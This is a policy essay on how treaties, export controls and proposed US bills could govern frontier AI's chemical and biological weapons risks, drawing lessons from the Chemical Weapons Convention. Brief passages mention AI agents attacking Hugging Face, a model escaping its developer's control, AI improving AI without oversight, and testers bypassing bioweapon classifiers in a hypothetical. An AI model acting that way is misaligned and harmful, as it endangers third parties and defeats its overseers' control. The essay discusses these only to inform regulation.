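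Executives from ten large companies met regularly with US officials during the negotiations. A 1989 conference in Canberra brought diplomats together with representatives of about 95% of the world's chemical production capacity, and led to an industry forum that advised the negotiators in Geneva. Governments also rehearsed inspections before they agreed on the treaty. A Conference on Disarmament report lists an Australian paper from February 1992 on a trial inspection of a chemical plant. Fred Webber, the head of the American association, later told the Senate that his industry had put the inspection rules through "live-fire tests over and over again", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry, business support CWC*.

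In June 1991 the companies wanted more inspection than governments did. They proposed that any plant capable of making weapons agents or their ingredients be open to random visits, even if it had never made any. This would have spread the burden beyond Western producers and made it harder to cheat at an ordinary factory. The US government liked the idea at first, then worried that inspectors would gain access to secret military sites, and the negotiators adopted a narrower version.

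In return, companies received protection for their trade secrets. They can cover sensitive equipment during a visit, and governments can agree with the OPCW in advance on what inspectors will see at a particular plant. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that inspections might only slightly increase the risk of industrial espionage.

Trade gave them another reason to support the treaty. It restricts sales of listed chemicals to countries that have not joined, and Webber warned that American companies could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in overseas sales if the United States stayed out, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Business backs the CWC*. Opponents such as the Heritage Foundation argued in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* that inspections would impose heavy costs on companies. Only days before the treaty took effect, the Senate approved it by 74 votes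 to 26, according to Process Engineering's *Chemical weapons ban in force*.

AI companies share some of these motives. They would also rather help write rules than have rules imposed on them, and they don't want the public to associate their chatbots with a mass killing. But chemical companies had already left the business that the convention banned, whereas a frontier model is an AI company's main product, and its dangerous skills come with the useful ones. AI companies also face no treaty that would threaten their foreign sales if their governments didn't join.

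### What the treaty achieved, and how long it took

The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection system is better at verifying the weapons governments declare than at finding the ones they hide. In July 2023, inspectors verified that the last declared chemical weapons in the world had been destroyed, according to the OPCW (2024). But Syria, which joined the convention in 2013 and handed over a stockpile, had kept some weapons back. In August 2026, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that the former Assad government had never reported, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

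The Convention also took about 25 years to negotiate and bring into force. Diplomats began work on it in the early 1970s and opened it for signature in January 1993, and it took effect on 29 April 1997. If talks on an AI treaty began now and took as long, inspections would start around 2050.

### A biological treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans biological weapons but has no body to check that countries comply. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972, then secretly ran a biological weapons programme called Biopreparat.

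In 1995 governments started negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and companies' secrets. American drug companies had also opposed routine visits. That autumn, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. In December the US government nevertheless proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the protocol collapsed.

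The American objection had some technical merit. An inspector at a chemical plant can compare the tonnes that went in with the tonnes that came out, but this does not work for organisms, because they multiply. A laboratory can use the same equipment it needs for vaccines to grow a dangerous organism from a tiny sample, then destroy it before a visit. Still, nothing replaced the rejected protocol. The biological convention has a support unit of a few people in Geneva, while the OPCW employs hundreds. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce it with an AI verification system, but no such system appears to be in operation.

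### The Australia Group

Governments can coordinate faster without a treaty. In 1984 UN investigators confirmed that Iraq was using chemical weapons against Iran. Iraq had bought many of the ingredients openly from foreign companies, because exporting countries controlled different chemicals or none. Australia responded by inviting those countries to agree on common controls. The Strategist's *As AI worsens WMD threat, Australia must lead response* (2025) presents the resulting Australia Group as a model for dealing with AI.

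The group first met in 1985. Its members agree on lists of chemicals, organisms and equipment, and each requires its exporters to get a licence for them. The group has no inspectors and cannot punish a member that ignores the lists. It took about a year to set up, which was too late to stop Iraq, which had already acquired much of what it needed. In 1988 Iraqi forces killed thousands of people with chemical weapons in the Kurdish town of Halabja.

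The group has already discussed the dual-use risks of AI, and its members could agree to license exports of particular models or design tools. Licensing would probably not affect open-weight models, because the group's controls on technology exempt information in the public domain. China is not a member. Governments would also have to settle whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, the question the United States left open when it withdrew its June 2026 directive.

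### How far the comparison with AI holds

Inspectors need something to measure. For chemicals this is weight, and for AI the best candidate is computing hardware. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that many of the steps in making advanced chips are each done by only one to three companies. By comparison, each type of equipment that nuclear exporters control has between six and 59 manufacturers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes tracking chips from the factory to the user through a global registry, with identity checks on buyers.

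Chips are therefore easier to count than chemicals, but the count is less informative. A tonne of a nerve agent ingredient will make as much nerve agent next year as it does now, while the same amount of computation produces a more capable model as training methods improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept this and want an expert panel to revise the limits regularly, based on how much computation models need to reach a given level of performance.

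Inspectors at a chemical plant can examine equipment and analyse samples, but in a data centre they would see racks of chips that look the same whether they are training a virology model or a translation tool. One proposal is for an auditor to send coded challenges to random chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether a chip is in use but not what it is computing. This protects the company's secrets, but someone still has to test the finished model.

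Testing a model is like sampling a chemical, except that a laboratory can identify a chemical with near certainty, while a model test can miss skills that a better prompt would reveal. Inspectors also need access to the model, which is the most valuable thing an AI company owns. A chemical company can cover a sensitive reactor with a sheet, but an AI company can't hide the model being tested. Inspectors could run their tests on the company's own computers so that the parameters never leave the building, much as CWC inspectors follow rules about where they may go in a plant.

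The comparison is weakest when it comes to separating weapons work from civilian work. Schedule 1 chemicals have almost no commercial use, so a treaty can come close to prohibiting them. No equivalent category exists for general-purpose models, because the same parameters serve both vaccine researchers and attackers. A plant that diverts chemicals to weapons also has less to sell, and its accounts may show the shortfall. Answering a dangerous question depletes no stock, so the only trace is in the record of the conversation, and international inspectors could not routinely read those records without spying on millions of people.

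A large AI model is difficult to hide while a company is training it, but easy to hide afterwards. The paper on an IAEA for AI estimates that the largest training run possible in 2030 would need about five gigawatts of power, as much as the biggest nuclear power stations produce. No government could hide that from satellites for long. But once training ends, the model is a file. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on an inexpensive portable drive.

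Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, conclude from such facts that methods borrowed from nuclear inspections are no longer enough. They wrote shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable open-weight model. Such models are a good reason not to rely on inspections to control who uses AI, but a weaker reason not to inspect the training of new models, since the largest still need data centres. The paper that favours an IAEA for AI concedes that its proposals would make much less sense if developers learned to train frontier models with far less computation or spread training across many small sites.

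### What existing bodies can require today

The OPCW has 193 member states and deep expertise in chemical weapons, but, as Sofi notes, it cannot make an AI company hand over its test results or delay a launch. Its powers over private companies come from its members' national laws, which concern chemicals. The convention forbids members to help anyone make chemical weapons and requires them to extend its prohibitions to people and companies on their territory. A company that knowingly helped would therefore be breaking national law. It is much less clear whether a company breaks that law when its chatbot helps a stranger without the company's knowledge.

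The OPCW has taken an interest in AI. IBM and Google DeepMind attended a meeting of experts it held in April 2024, according to the AiXist Consortium (2025). It then appointed a working group of 15 experts, whose report, *Artificial Intelligence* (OPCW, 2026), came out in March. The group was especially concerned that someone could combine AI tools that plan how to make a molecule with laboratories that run experiments for remote customers. That person could then obtain a chemical without buying the ingredients or equipment that inspectors traditionally watch for.

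Its recommendations involve contact with AI companies but impose no duties on them. It recommends that the OPCW keep a list of companies that sell chemical planning tools, with special attention to those that don't check their users, and warn them about the risks. The OPCW should also give governments a list of signs of misuse, such as unusual patterns of questions or sensitive questions asked anonymously. Companies could act on these suggestions immediately. However, the list of companies would cover sellers of specialised chemistry tools, and the maker of a general-purpose chatbot might not be on it.

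The OPCW would struggle to go further. Amending the convention requires a conference at which no member votes against the change. The ICCA, which represents the chemical industry internationally, already argues that the convention's terms limit the OPCW's work on chemical safety and security. AI is further from the convention's original purpose than either of those.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a similar problem. It inspects nuclear material under agreements with governments, and Pan and Cheng note that it has no mandate to monitor AI models that terrorists might use. They also doubt it could update its security guidance as quickly as the technology changes. Since obtaining nuclear material is the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon, the agency's existing work probably does more to prevent an AI-assisted bomb than inspecting models would.

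UN Security Council Resolution 1540 is broader than the weapons treaties. The council adopted it in 2004, when governments feared that terrorists would obtain weapons of mass destruction through smuggling networks. It obliges every country to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" against non-state groups that try to make or acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and against anyone who assists them. It also requires controls on related materials, a term it defines to include technology on a country's own control lists. If a government put a dangerous model on its list, the resolution would arguably oblige it to control that model.

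The resolution binds governments, not companies, and does not mention AI. A committee reviews what countries report but cannot fine anyone. Pan and Cheng want governments to declare that the resolution covers AI that could help terrorists build weapons. This would take little time or effort, because it needs no new treaty, and would give legislators an international duty to cite when they propose national rules. Each country would still decide for itself which laws were "appropriate".

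### Proposals for an international AI agency

The best-known proposal is a new body modelled on the IAEA. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes how an International AI Agency could grow from the network of national testing institutes. The institutes would first evaluate models together, then agree on common safeguards. The agency would later monitor whether countries enforced these safeguards, and eventually try out inspections of data centres. Like the IAEA, it would also help countries share in the technology's benefits, which would give those without AI companies a reason to join.

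A separate agreement would allow countries to import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulation. This resembles the CWC's restrictions on trade with countries that haven't joined it. The agreement would give countries that depend on imported chips a powerful incentive to comply, but those that can make their own would have less reason to do so.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would go further and stop anyone from training a model above an agreed limit. Some of their eleven mechanisms, such as export controls, already exist, while others depend on chips that can enforce a limit on computation. They acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist. A cap would also prevent a great deal of harmless research in order to remove a few dangerous skills, so the case for it rests more on fears of losing control of AI than on weapons.

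Pan and Cheng prefer economic incentives to inspections. They suggest taxing each AI product according to how much it could contribute to CBRN risks. Companies could lower their tax by making their models safer or by building tools for weapons inspectors, and governments could reward responsible companies with tax credits and easier access to chips. The tax would fall on the companies best placed to reduce the danger. But Pan and Cheng admit that the risks may be impossible to quantify precisely, which would make the tax hard to calculate. A company that gives away an open-weight model might also have no sales to tax.

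### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as first-day signatories, including Canada, France, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government posted a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the company Sakana AI.

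The signatories promise to develop a common way of evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to CBRN weapons and hacking. They will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, as GovAI recommended for biological tests in Europe. Companies promise to disclose known risks and to be able to shut down models under their control. They also acknowledge the danger of people removing safeguards from open-weight models, but do not say what they will do about it.

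The Paris Call is vaguer than the CWC. It contains no thresholds, deadlines or inspections, and companies accept independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The published versions also differ on verification. The Dutch and Élysée versions of *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include it among the urgent priorities, while the Canadian version leaves it out. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth.

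A bigger weakness is that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). That would include the United States and China in the discussions, since both are G20 members.

### The UN appeal and the positions of China and the United States

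Two weeks after the Paris meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. A year is enough time for a declaration or a Security Council resolution, but very unlikely to be enough for an inspectorate. The chemical weapons inspectorate took more than two decades, even with the chemical industry pushing for it.

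China says it supports international governance of AI through the United Nations. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 backs talks on a UN institution for AI and calls for cooperation to stop terrorists from misusing the technology. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation. But the 2023 initiative opposes exclusive groups of countries and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt the supply of AI. China would see both in an agency that denied chips to countries it had not certified, particularly if the agency grew out of a network of American allies.

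In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so a global regulator without US participation would have few frontier models to inspect.

Chemical weapons may be a more promising subject for cooperation between the United States and China than AI as a whole. Both countries belong to the CWC, and both supported the OPCW's working group on AI. The United States helped fund the group, and China hosted its second meeting in Shanghai in June 2025.

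## Bills before the US Congress

Congress could impose duties on American AI companies that no treaty organisation can. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious bills on frontier models before Congress as of early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ on who tests the models and whether a company must wait for permission before releasing one.

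None of these proposals is law. Rep. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act dates from July, and she revised it in November. On 2 December, Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft, which they can still change before they introduce it. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service.

### Private auditors under the FRONTIER Act

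The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is short for the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft by Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that they turned the draft's provisions on frontier models into a separate bill and introduced it on 23 July, seven weeks after the draft appeared.

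Under the July version, a company would go through these steps:

1. It writes a safety framework that meets minimum requirements set by a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.
2. If it belongs to the highest of three tiers, "very large" developers, it also needs an assessment from an independent verification organisation. These are private bodies that the Under Secretary licenses.
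3. Before or at launch, it publishes a report on the model's capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risks. It may leave out trade secrets and details that could endanger security.
4. It releases the model without waiting for approval.
5. After the launch, it reports critical safety incidents to the Under Secretary. Large developers also report catastrophic risks, including those from their internal use of models.

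*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation per day. A company that left one violation uncorrected for a year could owe $365 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation. State attorneys general could also enforce the act if they opted in.

Under the earlier draft, a state or federal attorney general would have had to ask a court to block a dangerous model, as the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* explains. The July bill would let the Commerce Department suspend such a model's development or deployment without going to court first, according to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. Officials could act much faster, but a judge would hear the evidence only if the company sued.

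Hashim and colleagues call FRONTIER the least prescriptive of the three bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards. The Under Secretary could specify which subjects a framework must cover and how a verifier should work, but each company would still decide what level of help with a biological weapon is unacceptable.

### Permission first under the MONITOR Act

The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system. According to Hashim and colleagues, independent verification organisations would evaluate advanced models, and companies could not release them without approval. They consider this a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. The Center for American Progress had also called the administration's steps since April a de facto licensing regime.

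In both the FRONTIER and MONITOR systems, private bodies examine the model and the Commerce Department has power over it. But if officials do nothing, the company can launch under FRONTIER and not under MONITOR. MONITOR's licensing therefore puts the burden of proof on the company, much as Anthropic put it on itself when it applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4.

In September, before he announced the bill, Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies were one of the most promising suggestions, and he wanted a law requiring them at every company.

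### Government examiners under the SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test each model before the company deployed it, whether to customers or only to its own staff. Each model would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block its release if it seemed unacceptably dangerous.

Testing a model before internal use matters for weapons risks because an employee could misuse an unreleased model or a thief could steal it. The company may also be running it without the classifiers it would add for the public. On-site evaluators could also start during training instead of waiting for a finished model.

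Banks and nuclear power stations already have examiners of this kind. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors permanently at American reactors, where they can walk into the control room and see a problem before it appears in a report. An AI examiner would have a harder job, because a reactor's design changes little from year to year, while an AI company may replace its best model several times a year.

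The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This provision fits July's attack on Hugging Face by agents running on OpenAI's models, but it fits cases where a model helps someone make a weapon less well. If an attacker deliberately asks a model for help and then grows a virus, the model has taken no action against the victims, so a court might decide that the provision does not apply.

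Another provision would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or limit the inputs to their development. Hashim and colleagues see this mainly as a way to stop AI from building better AI without human oversight. Unlike the other proposals, it could also give slow tests of weapons risk time to finish before companies replace the models being tested. Active Site's laboratory trial took more than a year to prepare and run, and by then companies had replaced the models in it.

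Most of the act would take effect 18 months after it passed, but the Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately. The sponsors intend those powers for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's plan

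Anthropic has offered Congress a narrower bill. Politico obtained the confidential draft in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each company and its frontier models. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

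According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. By this account, the bill leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which California's SB 53 covers. Officials would also have to prove the danger to a court.

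"Imminent" is hard to apply here because Anthropic itself expects that making a known biological weapon with a model's help would take months. A judge could reasonably find that a model that had just given someone a sound plan created a foreseeable risk but not an imminent one. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. This is plausible because the Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 in June without going to court, although nobody knows whether a court would have upheld the order.

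Anthropic told Politico that the draft contained policies it had openly advocated since June. After the criticism, the company promised to rewrite the wording that would override some state laws.

In November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for considerably more regulation in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and a government power to block risky training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause. His plan is closer to the SAFE AI Act than to the company's October draft.

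### Who tests, who blocks and who appeals

| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI | Anthropic's October draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The company, plus licensed private verifiers for very large developers | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company | Registered evaluators, whom the company may pay |
| Who can block | Commerce Department | Commerce regulator, by withholding approval | Commerce Secretary | Government, through a court |
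| Main evidence | Company reports and verifiers' assessments | Verifiers' assessments | The government's own tests against federal standards | Evaluators' findings of an imminent, listed risk |
| How a company could contest a block | Sue after a suspension | Sue after a refusal | Sue after a block; sponsors promise due process | Argue its case before the block |
| Who sets the limit for CBRN risk | The company, in its framework | The regulator, when it decides on approval | The government, in its standards | Congress, for biological weapons only |

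A company can ordinarily challenge a federal agency's final decision in court, unless Congress has provided otherwise. The judge usually considers whether the decision was reasonable given the agency's evidence and does not repeat the scientific work. An agency with good records would therefore have an advantage in a dispute over biology.

Delay would help the government under MONITOR and the company under FRONTIER. A lawsuit can take longer than a model stays at the frontier, so a company that sued after a refusal under MONITOR might win the right to sell a model that was already outdated. Under FRONTIER, millions of people could already be using the model when the government suspended it, and a judge might hesitate to cut them off. Congress could reduce both problems by requiring courts to rule within a few weeks and to hear classified evidence in private.

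### One model under the three bills

Suppose all three systems are fully in force. A very large developer finishes training a model on 1 March and plans to launch it on 1 April. On 10 March, its staff discover that the model, without safeguards, gives expert-level help with a dangerous virus. The company's classifiers block nearly all such requests, but outside testers find a way around them in two days.

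Under FRONTIER, the company would have to report the risk to the Under Secretary, and its verifier could examine the tests. If the classifiers were adequate under the company's framework, it could still launch on 1 April. Officials would have 22 days to decide whether to suspend the model. Without a federal standard for how long safeguards must hold out, they would have to explain why two days was too short. The verifier might not report in time, since the earlier draft required reports only twice a year.

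Under MONITOR, the company would need the regulator's approval before launching the model. Officials who were unsure could withhold approval until the company had fixed the classifiers, without having to show that anyone was about to make a weapon. If the regulator could attach such conditions, the best outcome might be to approve the model for vetted vaccine researchers but not for the public. Meanwhile, the company's own staff might keep using the model, because the approval requirement applies to release.

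Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators inside the company would probably learn of the discovery the day it happened. They would test the model before the company's researchers could use it. If a federal standard required safeguards to withstand, say, two weeks of expert attack, this model would fail, and both the company and the evaluators would know why.

The result would be different during the SAFE AI Act's first 18 months, because the government would have no standards to apply and the Secretary would have to rely on the emergency power. The company could object that an unreleased model posed no immediate danger. The Secretary could answer that it would pose one when released on 1 April, but it would be better for Congress to settle this in the bill than to leave it to a court in the week before release.

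Under Anthropic's draft, the company could probably launch. Its classifiers would stop most users, so officials would struggle to convince a judge that a biological attack was imminent.

### A common hazard scale and an outright ban

All the bills depend on someone deciding when help with a pathogen becomes too dangerous, and companies define that threshold differently. A November 2026 proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, would create a common hazard scale based on nuclear and biosafety models.

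Biosafety shows how such a scale can work. American laboratories use four biosafety levels, each with its own requirements for equipment, training and access. Scientists can work with a harmless strain of *E. coli* on an open bench, but they need sealed rooms and protective suits to work with Ebola. The rules are much the same from one laboratory to another. Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on this system, but other companies can define their levels as they like.

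The best-known nuclear scale, by contrast, rates accidents and other events from one to seven after they happen. Chernobyl and Fukushima both received a seven. A similar scale for AI incidents would help officials compare reports, but they could not use it to decide whether to allow a model's release. That decision requires a scale that sets precautions in advance, as biosafety levels do.

A hazard scale would be useful under any of the three bills. FRONTIER's verifiers could use it to compare companies, and the regulators under MONITOR and SAFE could attach conditions to each level. A virus stays in the same category until scientists learn something new about it, but a model can become more dangerous when a user finds a better prompt or connects it to another tool, so officials would have to reassess models after release. They would also need separate ratings for chemical and biological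 skills, since a combined rating could hide a weakness in either.

The *AI Threat Prevention Act*, written by Hamza Chaudhry and published on 4 December, is a proposal from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. It would require independent safety tests before anyone uses or deploys certain AI systems and would ban the most dangerous ones. The institute specifically mentions the danger that AI could help build chemical and biological weapons.

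A ban would make sense for a system whose risks no safeguard could control. It is harder to justify for a general-purpose model, because vaccine researchers may need the same biological capabilities that make it dangerous. A specialised tool used mainly to make pathogens more harmful would be a better target.

### Whether the industry would control its own regulator

Companies have endorsed some of these rules. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive supported mandatory outside audits. Critics suspect such support serves the companies' interests. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture".

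Industry support proves little by itself, since chemical manufacturers also supported the Chemical Weapons Convention. A better test is which companies would bear the cost. FRONTIER's compulsory verification would apply to very large developers such as OpenAI but not to start-ups, so it gives the largest companies no obvious advantage. Licensing could give them one, because an established company can keep selling its old model while it waits for approval of the next, whereas a newcomer may have nothing to sell.

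Private verifiers have their own conflict of interest if their clients choose and pay them. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had this conflict and also earned large consulting fees from the company. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to oversee auditors and barred them from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

A simple calculation shows why the small number of AI companies makes this worse. Let F be the value of one client to a verifier and V the value of its whole business. Suppose a strict report always loses the client, while a lenient one carries a probability p that the regulator will find out and revoke the licence. Strictness pays only if

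pV > F.

With 50 equal clients, V is 50F, so the regulator needs to catch just over 2% of lenient reports. With five clients it must catch more than 20%, and with a single client even certain detection would not be enough. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which analyses an earlier federal blueprint, counts roughly five frontier laboratories. A verifier that specialised in them would therefore need close supervision.

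The July version of FRONTIER would require the Under Secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest and on when a verifier loses its licence. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but doubts that its verification is independent enough. He also wants companies to keep records as they work, because an auditor who arrives later may have only the company's version of events. Congress could go further and have the regulator assign verifiers and pay them from fees charged to every company, so that a company could not dismiss a strict verifier.

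Government examiners do not depend on clients for income, but they may come to sympathise with the people they work beside, or hope for a job with them. For this reason, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its resident inspectors stay at one site. AI companies pay far more than the government, so a rotation rule would also need a waiting period before examiners could join a company they had inspected. The waiting period would probably make recruitment harder.

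### Finding the staff

The SAFE AI Act needs the most government staff. If each of five companies had a resident team of eight and each evaluator cost $300,000 a year with overheads, the teams would cost $12 million a year. That is more than CAISI's annual budget of $10 million, and computing power and laboratory trials would cost extra. It is still a very small sum for the federal government, so money is a problem only if Congress refuses to provide it.

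Licensing has a similar weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that a requirement to test models before release is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. If five companies each submitted four models a year and each review occupied one team for six weeks, the reviews would take 120 team-weeks of work, enough to keep about three teams busy. But applications would not arrive evenly. In November, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI released their top models eight days apart.

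Supporters think private verifiers would solve this problem. The *Washington Examiner* article argues that CAISI cannot just run the tests, because good tests do not exist yet. Several competing verifiers might develop them faster than one agency. Policy Gradients also favours competition among verifiers whose licences can be revoked.

The Institute for Security and Technology replies that a private industry of assessors would have to start from nothing. It thinks government testing could be faster and more independent because there are so few companies to examine. For CBRN risks, this is the stronger argument. Competition helps develop tests that anyone can run, but tests of nuclear or secret biological knowledge need people with clearances, and several small firms would have to compete for them. A mixed system could let private firms examine a company's software and procedures while government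 specialists handled weapons.

FRONTIER would also give officials more work than its use of private verifiers suggests. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the duties of the Under Secretary, who would have to write rules for frameworks and verifiers, define a "substantial modification" to a model, review the thresholds and set up confidential reporting. Nobody could carry out the audits until the Under Secretary had licensed the first verifiers.

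All three bills would place the new regulator in the Commerce Department. An older proposal from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would instead give the Energy Department 90 days to start testing advanced AI systems. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes the testing program as mandatory, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The Energy Department's laboratories already employ nuclear weapons scientists with security clearances, and one of them, Los Alamos, ran a trial of AI in a biology laboratory. Commerce has more experience with AI companies, through CAISI and export controls. If Congress chooses Commerce, it should give the new regulator a legal right to borrow the Energy Department's experts, so that their help does not depend on goodwill between departments.

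### Secrecy and small developers

Every design would have to keep some evidence secret. FRONTIER's public reports could omit material for reasons of national security, public safety or trade secrecy, and these exemptions might cover most of what matters about a weapons test. State attorneys general could receive reports if they opted in, which would let more people notice a problem but also increase the risk that someone leaks dangerous details.

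Under a licensing system, secrecy would also make favouritism hard to detect. The regulator could help by publishing each decision and the category of risk behind it. Resident examiners would see the most and could be the hardest for the public to check. A yearly report to the congressional intelligence committees, which already handle classified material, would partly remedy this.

Compliance costs small developers a larger share of their income, but a small company can still train or distil a dangerous model. FRONTIER limits the cost for smaller developers by requiring public reports from all frontier developers but outside verification only from very large ones. In the hypothetical case above, a smaller company with the same model would not need a verifier. The Under Secretary could change the coverage thresholds, which would be a good safeguard provided that someone identified the company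 in time.

For biology, a test of skill would be a better trigger for a full evaluation than size. A small developer could run an inexpensive set of standard questions, and only a high score would lead to the full evaluation, at public expense. Most start-ups would avoid it, but the few whose models raise concern would not. None of the bills could do much about a capable open-weight model from abroad.

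### The cost of waiting 18 months

Hashim and colleagues think the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem is the delay before most of its duties start. If the act became law on 1 July 2027, those duties would start on 1 January 2029, less than three weeks before the end of Trump's term. The next administration would do nearly all the enforcement and might approach it differently.

Some delay is reasonable, because the government has to hire evaluators and write standards before companies can comply with them. The EU gave developers of general-purpose models a year after the AI Act entered into force before their first duties applied, and another year before it could fine them.

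But some duties need less than 18 months. The largest companies already publish safety frameworks and report incidents under California law, so a federal version of those requirements could begin within weeks. Protection against theft could also start early. Standards for AI models' chemical and biological skills might follow in six months, because companies and CAISI already test for them.

The emergency power is another concern because, for 18 months, it would let a Commerce Secretary halt a model without published standards, roughly as happened to Fable 5 in June. The act would at least give the Secretary clear legal authority, and its sponsors promise due process. Congress could also require emergency orders to lapse after 30 days unless the Secretary gives a judge the evidence for them.

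Approval before release would be slower in ordinary times. The US drug regulator aims to decide on a standard application for a new medicine in about ten months, whereas Anthropic released three top models between June and November 2026. A workable AI licence would need a decision within weeks. If officials missed the deadline, automatic approval would encourage companies to submit complicated applications, while automatic refusal would penalise them for the agency's lack of staff. A short extension for models that had reached a CBRN threshold would be a reasonable compromise, since most releases would not need it.

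### Prospects in the new Congress

Congress has considered many AI bills and passed few. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025, and Legisletter lists no later action.

Disputes over state law have been a major obstacle. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state AI laws. The July version of FRONTIER was narrower. It would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Trahan's November revision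 instead sets a federal minimum and adds a category of catastrophic risk for AI that improves itself. MONITOR and SAFE would also leave stronger state laws in place.

This removes one objection but may create another, because many Republicans and companies want a single national rule. Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised bill, though Trahan says they are still talking. California proposed its own emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in November. If states pass more such laws, companies may be willing to accept more requirements in exchange for one federal standard.

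The Senate has held separate negotiations. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. In October, Hashim and Irwin thought a reported bill from Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar was far from a deal (*Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026).

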